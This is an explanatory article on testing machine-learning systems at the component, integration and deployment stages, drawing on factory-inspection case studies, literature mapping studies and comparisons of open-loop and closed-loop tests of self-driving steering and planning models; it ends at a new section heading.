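# Testing machine-learning systems at integration and deployment, and why research concentrates on components

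## Component, integration and deployment testing

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. The result is a trained model, which might take a photograph of a metal part and label it "good" or "defective". People rarely use a model by itself. It is usually one part of a larger product, called an *ML component*. The whole product, including its ordinary software, its hardware and the people who use it, is an *ML-enabled system*. Testing means running the model or the system on chosen inputs and checking the results. Engineers can test at several points between training and daily use, and a pass at one point is often weak evidence that the next test will pass.

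Factory inspection is a convenient example because the task is simple and some engineers have published frank accounts of it. A camera photographs each product on the line, a model checks the image for defects, and an operator acts on the result.

### From stored photographs to the factory floor

Testing starts at a desk. Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024), in *Trimming the Risk*, describe an inspector for the printing on wooden popsicle sticks. The team had 1,212 labelled photographs, 700 of good prints and 512 of bad ones. It trained the model on 80% of them and kept the rest back to check it. This is a *component test*: a test of the model alone, usually its accuracy on stored data. (A component, in the definition of ISTQB, the international board that certifies software testers, is any part of a system that testers can test in isolation.)

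Abbassi's engineers required an F1 score of at least 90% before they would try a model on site, and they aimed for 95%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged parts that really are defective and recall R is the share of defective parts that the model flags. The stick-inspection model scored 93.2% and a second model, for glass bottles in packing boxes, scored 93.3%, so both passed. These scores show how closely the models agree with the human labels on photographs like the ones the team already had.

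The model then has to be connected to the rest of the system. In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) describe doing this at Silverline, a factory in Turkey that makes kitchen extractor hoods. Their system includes a camera on a robot arm, a second robot that presses buttons and runs functional tests, lights, a microphone, an electrical tester, a server and an operator's screen. An *integration test* checks whether the model and the parts it connects to work together. ISTQB's *CTAI Syllabus v2.0*, its 2026 course outline for testing AI, lists two things to check: whether the model receives its inputs as expected, and whether the other components use its predictions correctly.

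Integration and deployment tests are mostly pass or fail, as in ordinary software, and the faults are mostly similar too. At Silverline, both robots published their messages under the same names, and neither ran reliably until the engineers gave each robot a separate namespace. Operators at first had to start every program by hand in the right order. Some surfaces of the hoods lay beyond the arm's reach, so the camera could not photograph them and the model could not find scratches there. The team moved the camera platform and planned a new path. Improving the model's F1 score would not have fixed any of these problems.

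A *system test* measures the complete ML-enabled system against its requirements. For Silverline, one requirement was to cut the time spent checking each hood by 10%, and the time fell from 82 seconds to 61. The model took about 0.25 seconds to process each frame, but the operator saw the result about 0.5 seconds after the camera captured the frame, because moving data over the network added the rest. A test of the model alone would have missed half of that delay. The full delay was acceptable here but might not be on a faster line. Passing a system test shows that the product does its job under the conditions the testers chose.

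A *deployment test* tries the system on the hardware, inputs and users it will have, or already has, in service, where conditions may differ from those of earlier tests. At Silverline, overhead lamps threw reflections and shadows onto the glass and metal, which made the detector perform worse. Ünal and colleagues added and moved lights, fitted an anti-glare lens and retrained the model on photographs taken under the new lighting. The popsicle-stick and bottle inspection models had passed the 90% gate but did even worse in service. During on-site trials, the F1 score fell from 93.2% to 45.7% for the sticks and from 93.3% to 76.6% for the bottles. The lower scores come from 356 stick images and 455 bottle images, taken from periods that Abbassi and colleagues selected because the models were failing, so they don't represent a typical work shift.

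Other papers report the same kind of drop. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026), a competition paper on semiconductor inspection, reports that models trained on one production line often degrade catastrophically when the camera or lighting changes. In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025) tested several general-purpose models that use a text description of the defect instead of training photographs. All of them did well on public benchmarks but failed on the team's own factory images.

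The deployment setting also includes the users. Silverline's detector was right about 85% of the time, and Ünal's team accepted that for a pilot because an operator checks every region the model flags. The operator can dismiss false alarms, which made up most of the errors, but is much less likely to catch a defect the model misses, because nothing draws attention to it and operators looked at the product 82% less with the cell running. The published performance indicators cover checking time, staffing, mental workload and job confidence, but not the number of defective hoods that got through. Operators found the work less mentally demanding, but some were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI, and their scores for readiness to use new technology were lower with the cell (2.88) than without it (3.18). Lamps age and products change, so passing a deployment test once doesn't show that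 the system will keep working.

### Why a pass means less for a learned model

Learned models add further difficulties, most of which start with the lack of a specification. The chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* in Kästner's *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) compares two kinds of test. The first checks that a hand-written function for computing the next date turns 28 February 2011 into 1 March and 28 February 2020 into 29 February. A single wrong answer means that the function has a bug. The second loads a trained model and some labelled data and requires an accuracy above 0.9, so it passes even if the model gets nearly a tenth of the examples wrong.

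There is a good reason for such leniency. As Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out, people turn to machine learning because they have no specification to begin with. Tax software that is right for 98% of users is broken, since the rules settle the correct answer for everyone. Nobody can write down, line by line, which arrangements of pixels amount to a scratch. So engineers set the pass mark on an average, and averages conceal a good deal:

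- *Where the errors are.* Silverline's 85% covers every hood, but the false alarms clustered on the white ones, whose backlit button icons look like defects against a white background. A factory that made only white hoods would have a noticeably worse inspector than one that made only black hoods.
- *Which average it is.* Adding up the correct answers that Abbassi's team reports for the failing stick inspector gives an accuracy of about 76%, on the images where its F1 score was 45.7%.
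- *How firm it is.* A fifth of 1,212 photographs is about 242. If the 93.2% were a plain accuracy, sampling error on a set that size would be roughly three percentage points either way, which is the whole distance between the score and the 90% gate.

Outputs can also vary when nothing seems to have changed. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same photographs may give different answers for some of them. A frozen model is mostly repeatable, though ISTQB notes that large networks can still give different answers because of rounding and differences between chips. For an inspector, the larger source of variation is probably the photographs themselves, since two photographs of the same part are never quite identical. A single right or wrong answer is therefore weak evidence, and the syllabus calls for test sets large enough to give statistically significant results.

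Scoring even one answer requires a *test oracle*, a way to tell whether the output is right. The calendar is the oracle for the date function. The inspector's oracle is a person who has looked at the part, and people can disagree about a faint mark. The live line usually has no oracle, because labelling every part by hand would defeat the purpose of the machine. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute. In Abbassi's bottle inspector, wrong answers with high enough confidence to pass a filter made up 3.8% of the validation images and 30.5% of the images from the bad period on site.

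One way to test without an oracle is *metamorphic testing*, in which testers change the input in a way that should not alter the answer, such as brightening the photograph slightly, and check that the answer stays the same. This method finds real faults, but passing its tests does not show that a model is reliable, because a model that calls every part "good" would pass them all.

*Test adequacy* is a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the thing tested. For written code, the usual measure is coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests run. A neural network has no comparable branches, so researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, report that later studies found little or no link between neuron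 coverage and how well the tests probe the model. Newer measures compare the test data with the training data. This comparison is wrong, or at least incomplete, for a factory, which needs to know how closely the test photographs resemble those the camera will take on the line. Chandrasekaran's team considers the failure to measure this a significant drawback of existing methods.

The last difficulty appears when engineers combine components. If two hand-written modules each meet their specification, engineers have at least a basis for reasoning about the pair, but accuracy scores don't provide one for a pair of models. Suppose one model finds the part in the picture, a second evaluates it, and each is right 90% of the time. Both will be right on between 80% and 90% of parts, depending on how often they fail on the same ones, which engineers can't work out from the two scores.

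Improving one component can make the whole system worse. Kästner and colleagues retell a case from an image-captioning system in which one model lists the objects in a picture, a second writes candidate sentences and a third picks the best. For a photograph of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the system wrote that the bear was sitting on a computer. Researchers corrected the object list by hand, but the new caption included a person who was not there. Later models may have learned to compensate for the usual mistakes of earlier ones, which is a strong reason to retest the whole system after every change, including improvements.

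### Three stages and the claim about them

In October 2023, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Virginia Tech, partly funded by the US Defense Department, divided the testing of machine-learning systems into three stages. At the component stage, testers evaluate the model on its own. At the integration and deployment stage, they evaluate the system that combines the model with other components, learned or not. The third stage, once the system is in operation, includes monitoring it for changes in its inputs, retraining it, and checking that retraining has not broken anything that used to work. The abstract calls this stage "post-deployment" and the body of the report calls it "maintenance".

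The abstract contrasts "significant research" on components with the later stages, where "limited work is reported on T&E in the remaining two stages" (T&E is test and evaluation). The chapter on integration and deployment makes a narrower claim about that stage alone, that to the best of the group's knowledge "only a limited amount of work is reported" compared with the component level. The group made this judgement after surveying the literature. They also knew of no work on the difficulties of testing systems that chain several models together, or on testing the improvised "glue code" that links the parts. Their judgement may have been wrong or may no longer hold, but people who build these systems make similar complaints. Ünal and colleagues remark that most publications in their field report how an algorithm performs in controlled settings and contain little about what happens at installation.

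Terminology varies across the field. *Standard Glossary of Terms Used in Software Testing* (Hamburg and Born, 2022) lists "ML model testing" as a separate test level, and the ISTQB syllabus reserves "component testing" for the parts that contain no AI. The Virginia Tech usage, which treats the model itself as a component, is simpler for comparing stages.

Its weak point is that the middle stage combines integration and deployment, which can fail separately. Silverline's two robots would have drowned out each other's messages in any laboratory, even under perfect light, and an engineer could have found that fault without a single hood. The glare, however, depended on conditions in the factory. It would have made the verdicts worse even if every cable and program had worked, the photographs had arrived on time and the verdicts had reached the screen. A system can therefore be well integrated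 and still fail in its setting, but a team that has shown the parts fit together may treat the whole stage as done.

Integration tests need the real interfaces but can often use simulated inputs, whereas deployment tests need the real inputs and users, or realistic substitutes. For a system that inspects parts, recorded photographs can cover much of this need, because the system's output for one part does not affect the next photograph. A car's steering, however, changes what its camera records next. Replaying recorded images (an *open-loop* test) omits that effect, which a *closed-loop* test includes by letting each output affect the next input.

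If the 2023 claim is right, research concentrates on component testing, the stage that the popsicle inspector passed. It remains unclear why, when so many of the failures that engineers describe come later. It is also unclear what integration and deployment testing would have to include to be systematic rather than improvised by each team on site.

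## How much research addresses each stage

Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave no numbers to support their 2023 claim that researchers have neglected integration and deployment. Other researchers have counted papers, and the most useful count is from 2020.

### Seventy papers

Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, in *Testing Machine Learning based Systems*, published a systematic mapping study in 2020. In a study of this kind, researchers search databases with a fixed query and sort what they find into categories. Riccio's team ran the search in February 2019, examined 1,175 candidates and kept 47, then found 23 more by following citations. They sorted the resulting 70 papers by the level at which each one tests:

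| Level | What the tests examine | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The training data, or the data arriving in use | 5 |
| Model | One trained model in isolation | 45 |
| Integration | How models and other parts interact | 1 |
| System | The whole product against its requirements | 19 |

Component testing, where a model is tested alone, accounts for 64% of the papers, and integration testing for about 1%. The one integration paper studies several models interacting inside a self-driving car. Riccio's team give the example of a car with one model for keeping to the lane and another for protecting pedestrians. Even if both work perfectly, the software that combines them still needs a rule for what to do when avoiding a pedestrian means leaving the lane. A second paper, on two vision models in a pipeline, also deals with integration, but the team classified it under "system", so the true count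 might be two.

The 19 system-level papers contain very little deployment testing, if that means testing with the real hardware, inputs and users. Riccio's scheme has no separate deployment level, and a system test can take place in simulation or in the field. According to the study's lists, 14 of the 19 papers used a simulator. Of the other five, three report no experiment, one works through a single example, and one describes an evaluation on an industrial partner's system.

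Of the 70 papers, 52 date from 2018 or 2019, so the count covers the field's first boom, before products built on large language models. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (Sherin, Khan and Iqbal, 2019), an even earlier mapping, can't be used to check the count because it sorted its 37 papers by type of contribution and technique, not by test level.

### What the component researchers built

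The model-level papers produced usable testing techniques. Metamorphic testing, the most common way to handle the lack of an oracle, appears in 22 of the 50 papers for which Riccio's team recorded an oracle. Tian and colleagues, for example, altered road photographs to imitate bad weather or a distorting lens. A steering model should give roughly the same angle for the altered photograph as for the original. The tester has to choose the alteration carefully, because mirroring the road should reverse the steering angle, and a test that required the same angle would fail a good model.

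*Fuzzing* began as a way to crash ordinary programs by feeding them random or malformed inputs. A neural network rarely crashes, so researchers look for a changed answer instead. In the version by Guo and colleagues, a program alters an image too slightly for a person to notice and runs the model on it. A changed prediction counts as a failure. If the altered image also activates enough new neurons, the program keeps it and alters it again.

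That last step relies on neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues proposed. A neuron counts as activated if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold, so tests that activate 8,000 of a network's 10,000 neurons score 80%. Ma and colleagues made the measure finer by splitting the range of each neuron's output on the training data into *k* buckets and counting the share of all buckets that the tests reach. With *k* = 100, the same network has a million buckets.

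Neuron coverage is only weakly analogous to code coverage. If no test runs a branch of hand-written code, a bug there will stay hidden. Activating a neuron does not rule out faults, because the network can handle one input correctly and fail on another that activates the same neurons. Riccio's team also report Kim and colleagues' objection that some inputs activate more neurons than others without being better tests. Later studies supported these doubts, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that generating tests to raise coverage does not improve the test set and produces some unrealistic inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzers can still be useful, because a prediction that flips when it shouldn't is a failure, but their coverage score isn't a good reason to stop testing.

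Researchers have nevertheless kept working on coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a manual search of four leading software-engineering conferences and three journals, which found 44 papers on the subject from October 2017 to April 2025. These were only the starting set for a wider search, but there were almost as many of them as the 45 papers that Riccio's team found on model testing of every kind.

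By 2019, researchers had applied few of these techniques at the later stages. Four of the 22 papers on metamorphic testing apply it at system level, so it can be used there. None of the 19 system-level papers examines the network's internals, which is necessary for measuring neuron coverage.

### Tests in open-source projects

Engineers might be testing integration even if academics aren't writing about it. In *Studying the Practices of Testing Machine Learning Software in the Wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in public code. They took the 500 most-starred of 29,972 GitHub repositories and narrowed them to 11 projects that contained a trained model and had tests in Python or C/C++. The projects include Apollo (a self-driving platform), DeepSpeech (speech recognition) and paperless-ng (document filing). The team read and labelled a sample of 1,588 test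 cases.

Their table of test types has model tests in 100% of projects, integration tests in 33% and end-to-end tests, which run the whole product from start to finish, in 11%. Those figures would suit the 2023 claim nicely, but the one for integration doesn't hold up:

- *The number of projects is unclear.* Most of the table's percentages are ninths (11%, 22%, 33%, 67%, 89%), and the text sometimes refers to nine systems and sometimes to eleven. On a base of nine, 33% means three projects.
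- *The text contradicts the table.* In the text, Openja's team put integration tests among the types that at least 90% of the systems use.
- *Three projects is too few.* The team also break the test cases down by field of application, and integration tests appear in all four fields: 12.1% of cases in application platforms, 6.4% in recommendation systems, 6.1% in language and speech systems and 1.2% in computer vision. That takes at least four projects.

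The 33% is therefore probably an error, and the true share may be close to 90%. Even if 33% were correct, three out of nine projects would be weak evidence about projects in general. A random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 70%, and this sample isn't random because the team picked popular projects.

Averaged over the projects, unit tests (of small pieces of code) make up 29.2% of test cases, model tests 27%, input tests 18.4%, system tests 8.3% and integration tests 6.1%. End-to-end tests round to 0%. In nupic, a platform for analysing data over time, they are 0.3% of the sampled cases, or about one test. So most of these projects probably have some integration tests, but not many.

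It is harder to say whether that is too few. Software engineers often recommend a "test pyramid", with many small, fast tests and a few large, slow ones, so a well-tested project would also have fewer integration tests than unit tests. A repository is also a poor record of deployment tests, because Apollo's developers, for example, could drive a car around a track for a week without adding a test file to GitHub.

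### Counts and complaints since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat Riccio's count, so it is uncertain how far the distribution has shifted. The closest thing to an update is *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a mapping study of how researchers validate AI agents, meaning systems in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. It covers a different population from Riccio's and sorts papers by "validation dimension" instead of by the four levels. One reviewer did all the screening. One database query named particular dimensions while the core query did not, which could inflate the counts for those dimensions. The paper states that its "gaps" are only places with few publications and that it did not assess the quality of the evidence. Riccio's table calls for the same caution, because it counts a paper on handwritten digits the same as a year of work on a vehicle.

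Other recent authors make the same complaint without giving counts. Ahmed (2026), in *CTML*, writes that current testing concentrates on models and overlooks data pipelines and the infrastructure that serves predictions. He proposes a framework that tests the data, the model and the pipeline throughout a system's life. He tried it on 10,000 synthetic sensor readings for industrial equipment, so his evidence doesn't cover deployment. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) attributes failures in integration, deployment and operation to a limited view of testing. It gives model developers a list of quality attributes, with example tests, to help them work out what the surrounding system requires. The list is a sensible way to improve component tests, but it doesn't extend testing beyond the component.

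These papers show that people in the field still see a gap. But they are weak evidence of its size, because authors who propose a new testing method have a reason to call existing ones inadequate.

### What counts as research on the later stages

People who work on self-driving cars have been testing whole systems in simulation for years, so they might find it odd that Chandrasekaran's team claimed in 2023 that the later stages lack a systematic way of finding failures. Going by Riccio's lists, 17 of the 19 system-level papers concern vehicles. Several of them look for failures systematically, using a search method. A program sets up a simulated scene by choosing, for example, where a pedestrian starts and how thick the fog is. It runs the car through the scene, measures how close the car came to a collision, and adjusts the scene to make the next run more dangerous.

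The claim was therefore wrong about system tests of vehicles when it was made. But without the vehicle papers, Riccio's set contains just two system-level papers. Simulation also can't settle how a model will perform once deployed, because a simulated road may differ from a real one in ways that affect the model. Riccio's team lists transferring results from simulator to road among the unsolved problems.

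A broader objection is that these surveys searched in the wrong place. Riccio's query returned 25,082 English-language computer science papers from Scopus, a large database of abstracts. The team kept only the 1,035 from venues with "software" in the name. Most of the discarded papers were surely irrelevant, since the query would match almost any paper that described training and testing a model. But none of the 23 papers that the team later added through citations had appeared in the database results, so the search missed work that the team itself considered relevant.

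Riccio's team would certainly have missed work that goes by another name. When a web company shows a new recommendation model to a random half of its users and compares the two halves, its engineers call this an online experiment or A/B test. When a hospital randomly assigns patients to care with or without an AI tool, doctors call it a clinical trial. Both use real inputs and real users, so both are deployment tests. The team would have excluded most such studies even if it had found them, because it accepted only papers that propose a technique for testing or supporting testing, and a trial that measures whether one product helps patients does not.

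The dispute is therefore partly about what "research on deployment testing" means. If it means studies that evaluate a system in use, the 2023 claim is unproven, because neither Riccio's team nor Chandrasekaran's counted the medical and commercial literature. If it means general methods that another team could apply, such as a way to decide which site conditions to test and when to stop, the claim is much more plausible. A well-run trial can show that a tool works in twelve hospitals without helping anyone decide which faults to look for in another hospital.

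There also seems to be little peer-reviewed research on *MLOps*, the practice of releasing, monitoring and updating models. In *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment*, Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues (2026) reviewed 103 web sources by practitioners because, they say, peer-reviewed studies of the subject "remain limited". Their review can't confirm this, since it excluded scientific papers. Of the 103 sources, 53 recommend a mature automated pipeline for building, testing and releasing models. Nine recommend automatic rollback when a new version does worse than the old one, seven recommend first trying a model in a staging environment (a copy of the live setup), and three recommend a separate environment for acceptance testing by users. These figures may understate the interest in tests, because the search terms concerned architecture and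 did not include "testing". Still, the practitioners seem to say more about how to automate tests than about which tests to run.

The shortage of research on the stage after deployment is narrower than Chandrasekaran's team suggest in their abstract. In the body of the report, they write that detecting drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answers, has "attracted significant attention", and they cite 16 papers on it. Eight of Riccio's 70 papers also deal with monitoring systems in use. The shortage is mostly in research on retesting a system after someone changes one of its parts.

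The newest objection concerns language-model agents, which were little studied when the Virginia Tech group wrote. In an agent benchmark, testers give a task, such as repairing a fault in a program, to a language model and its *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions. The agent works through many steps, each of which affects what it sees next, and a script or a person checks the result. Such benchmarks are closed-loop tests of a whole system, and researchers now publish many of them. If someone repeated Riccio's count today and included them, the share of system-level papers would probably be well above 27%.

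That would leave the other two gaps mostly unchanged. A benchmark tests the agent on preset tasks, usually in a sandbox, rather than with the files, permissions and staff of a company that installs it. The benchmark also treats model and harness as a single unit. When a run fails, an engineer can't tell from the score alone whether the model made a bad decision or the harness passed it only part of a file. An integration test would have to distinguish between the two.

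## Steering networks tested on recorded images and in simulation

Self-driving cars are a good first case because researchers have run component and whole-system tests on the same models and compared the results. A steering network is a simple component that takes images from a camera at the front of the car and outputs one number, the steering angle.

An open-loop test compares the network's steering angle for each frame of a recorded drive with the angle the human driver chose. Even if the network steers towards the ditch, the next recorded frame still shows the car in the middle of its lane. In a closed-loop test the network drives the car, usually in a simulator, because trying an unproven network on a real road is expensive and dangerous.

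### Ninety scenarios tested both ways

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) used two steering networks to make what they describe as the first experimental comparison of offline and online testing. They added a third network in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), where they tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, all from a public self-driving challenge organised by the online-course company Udacity. On the challenge's recorded test video, 5,614 frames from a real road, the networks' average errors were about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees respectively, so judging by this component test alone, all three steer rather well.

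The team described a driving scene with 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather and speed, and generated 90 scenarios that together cover every pair of attribute values. They ran each scenario through both tests in PreScan, a commercial simulator. For the open-loop test, PreScan produced images from a car that followed the road correctly and labelled each image with the correct steering angle. For the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car. PreScan generated the images for both tests, so image quality can't explain a difference between the results.

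The open-loop score is the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|, where θᵢ is the correct steering angle for frame i, θ̂ᵢ is the network's angle and n is the number of frames. The closed-loop score is the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane during the run. The team set the closed-loop pass mark at about one metre, on expert advice that a smaller departure is safe. They calculated a matching open-loop mark of about 2.5 degrees, the steering error that would carry a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The 2.7 seconds is a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time.

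These are the results for Komanda:

| | Average error under 2.5° (open-loop pass) | Average error 2.5° or more (open-loop fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed within about 1 m of lane centre (closed-loop pass) | 13 | 1 |
| Strayed further (closed-loop fail) | 53 | 23 |

Ul Haq and colleagues report that the two tests disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% (54 of 90) for Komanda. The open-loop test was too favourable in 53 of Komanda's 54 disagreements, and in 150 of the 152 across all three networks. In the other two cases, the network had only just failed the open-loop test, and the road was too short for the car to drift all the way out.

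The disagreement rate depends on where the pass marks sit, so the failure rate after an open-loop pass may be a more useful measure. Across the three tables, the car strayed in 224 of 270 closed-loop runs, or 83%. In the 194 scenarios where the network had passed the open-loop test, it strayed in 150, or 77%. An open-loop pass therefore lowered the chance of failure by only about six percentage points, which makes it almost useless for predicting closed-loop success. An open-loop fail was more informative, because the car strayed in 74 of the 76 scenarios where the network had failed that test.

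These percentages may not apply to other cars, partly because the networks drove poorly. The recorded video shows only sunny weather, while the scenarios include rain and snow. A better network would pass both tests more often, so the disagreement rate would fall even if open-loop testing were no better at finding faults.

The 2.5-degree mark is also lenient. The team based it on 30 km/h, the slowest speed they used on normal roads, and the same calculation at 60 km/h gives about 1.25 degrees. They report that with a 1.25-degree mark, many disagreements remained and the open-loop test was still too favourable, but they don't give the new counts.

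### How small errors add up

A car travelling at speed v with a heading error φ relative to its lane moves sideways at v sin φ. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, an error of one degree gives a sideways speed of about 0.15 metres per second. Uncorrected, the car is one metre off centre after about seven seconds, yet an average error of one degree passes the open-loop test easily. The team set the pass mark at 2.5 degrees because a car with that error takes about 2.7 seconds to drift a metre. The mark therefore allows for less than three seconds of accumulated error, although a drive lasts much longer.

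This calculation simplifies a steering error to a fixed error in heading. A real steering error curves the car's path, so the heading error keeps growing. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase stayed one degree off, the car would follow a circle with a radius of about 155 metres and drift one metre in only about two seconds. But the network may steer back when the lane shifts to one side in the camera image. Whether errors build up depends mostly on how the network responds when the car is already off centre. A recording of a competent driver contains few off-centre views, so an open-loop test barely measures this response.

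The mean absolute error also does not reflect the direction of errors. If a network steers alternately two degrees too far left and two degrees too far right, its average error is two degrees, but the car weaves only a little and stays in its lane. A network that always steers one degree too far left has half the average error but is more likely to leave the road. In one scenario that Ul Haq and colleagues examined closely, the open-loop error was below one degree on every frame, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

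### Trying to predict where the tests agree

Each simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer, and the whole study took about 350 hours. Engineers could skip the simulator in conditions where they knew the open-loop result was reliable. The team tried to find such conditions in three steps. First, they used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to pick out the attributes most closely linked to agreement. Then they used a rule-learning program to turn those attributes into if-then rules. Finally, they ran new scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about ten percentage points.

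No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The best one, for Chauffeur on straight roads with paved ground, had looked 90% accurate on a small number of scenarios in the second step, so the extra runs in the third step were worthwhile. The most accurate rule overall predicted disagreement for Autumn on curved roads and was right 95% of the time. That rule helps an engineer decide where to simulate first, but it doesn't reduce the number of simulations needed.

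The rules also differed from one network to the next. For Chauffeur, curved roads predicted that the two tests would agree, though with only 55% accuracy. Chauffeur steered badly on curves, so it tended to fail both tests there. An engineer would have to learn new rules for each network, which would require many of the simulations that the rules were supposed to save.

Ul Haq and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that engineers can't use open-loop results to reduce the effort of closed-loop testing. Almost every open-loop fail was also a closed-loop fail, so a team could reject networks that fail an open-loop test and simulate only the networks that pass. But it would still have to simulate every scenario that a network passed, and these made up 72% of the total in this study.

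### Open-loop scores in 2026

The three networks date from 2016. Many newer systems use a *planner*, a model that outputs a path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering angle. The traditional open-loop score for a planner is displacement error, the distance between its path and the one the human driver took. A planner therefore scores worse if it passes a parked van on a slightly different path from the human's, even if both paths are safe.

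NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, scores the consequences of the plan instead. It works out where the car would go over the next four seconds if it followed the plan, while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score is:

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

In NAVSIM's score, NC (no at-fault collision) and DAC (staying on the drivable area) multiply everything else, so causing a crash can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures the time margin before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 0.92. NAVSIM is still an open-loop test, because the planner never receives new input that reflects the effects of its plan.

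*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The comparison uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Lower displacement error is better, so a useful displacement measure would have a correlation near −1 with the driving score.

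The team report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven planners. It may be even weaker, since the seven pairs of scores in their table give −0.14. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score. The NAVSIM score correlated much more strongly with driving score, at 0.90 across eight planners.

The samples are very small, so the rough 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.5 to 0.98 for the 0.90 correlation and about −0.9 to 0.5 for the −0.36. The data can hardly rule out that displacement error predicts driving as well as NAVSIM does. The two samples also share only three planners, and their driving scores come from different versions of Bench2Drive's scoring rules. Those three planners do support Wang's conclusion, because NAVSIM ranks UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt in the same order as the closed-loop test, while displacement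 error ranks them in reverse order.

Even with a correlation of 0.90, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rank three of the 28 possible pairs among the eight planners differently. One is the top pair, so choosing the NAVSIM leader, DriveSuprim, would mean missing SparseDriveV2, which scores higher in closed-loop driving (89.2 against 83.0). This reversal might be noise, though, because Wang and colleagues put the variation between repeated runs at about 5 points.

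The other two reversals involve SafeDrive, which is third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. It has the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but makes less progress than the two leaders. Wang's team think it drives too cautiously and that Bench2Drive penalises it for being slow. This explanation doesn't quite fit their data, because they say the scoring rules for these eight results move slow-driving penalties into a separate efficiency measure and relax the time limit. SafeDrive might still lose points by getting stuck in traffic, but nobody has shown that it does.

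Progress was the best single predictor of closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The lower correlation does not show that collisions matter less, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them, and such similar scores could predict little.

Two limits would remain even if the team added more planners. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses very little on NAVSIM, but on a long route it might miss a green light and then run out of time. The recorded traffic also can't react to the planner. If the planner cuts in front of another car, that car continues as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve.

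Wang and colleagues also describe a 2025 result from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures change together in a regular way as developers add data and computing power. This relationship does not hold between families with different architectures.

The Waymo result and the 0.90 are both compatible with Ul Haq's findings, because they concern averages. Ul Haq's team tested whether a network's open-loop result on a particular road predicts its closed-loop result on the same road. Open-loop and closed-loop averages over hundreds of scenes can rise and fall together even if the results for individual roads don't match. A company enlarging its own model can therefore reasonably use open-loop error to judge whether the next version is likely to be better, but it should use simulation to choose between rival designs. In either case, it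 needs closed-loop tests to find out where the car will leave the road.

### Faults in the closed-loop test

So far the closed-loop result has been taken as correct, but closed-loop tests are also software and can have faults. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026) found several in Bench2Drive.

The comfort score divides a route into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and similar quantities stay within set limits. A stationary car meets every limit, so each second it stands still counts as comfortable. Moving cars rarely met them all, partly because of coding errors. The software treated data recorded 20 times a second as if it were recorded 10 times a second, and it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated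 at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. When the team fixed the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

A second fault affects the driving score. A planner outputs a path, so the benchmark needs a controller to turn that path into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the path. In some scenarios it did this in more than half the frames. This can bring the car back on course regardless of the model's plan, which hides the build-up of errors that closed-loop testing is supposed to reveal.

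Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed this override and tested two models on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. The other model, VAD, scored 52.4 with the override and 52.5 without it. With the override in place, a dummy driver that ignored its cameras and steered towards the route points at a constant speed scored 48.6, nearly as much as either model. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's drop is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

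The override doesn't necessarily undermine the 0.90 correlation. UniAD already had the lowest driving score of Wang's eight planners, so a lower score would not change the ranking. SparseDriveV2 doesn't use the default controller. Aghajanzadeh's team did not check the other six planners, so some of those planners' scores may be too high.

Mismatched units and a controller that overrides the model are integration faults, and here they were in the test itself. The people who published Bench2Drive scores apparently didn't notice them for a long time.

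### From the simulator to the road

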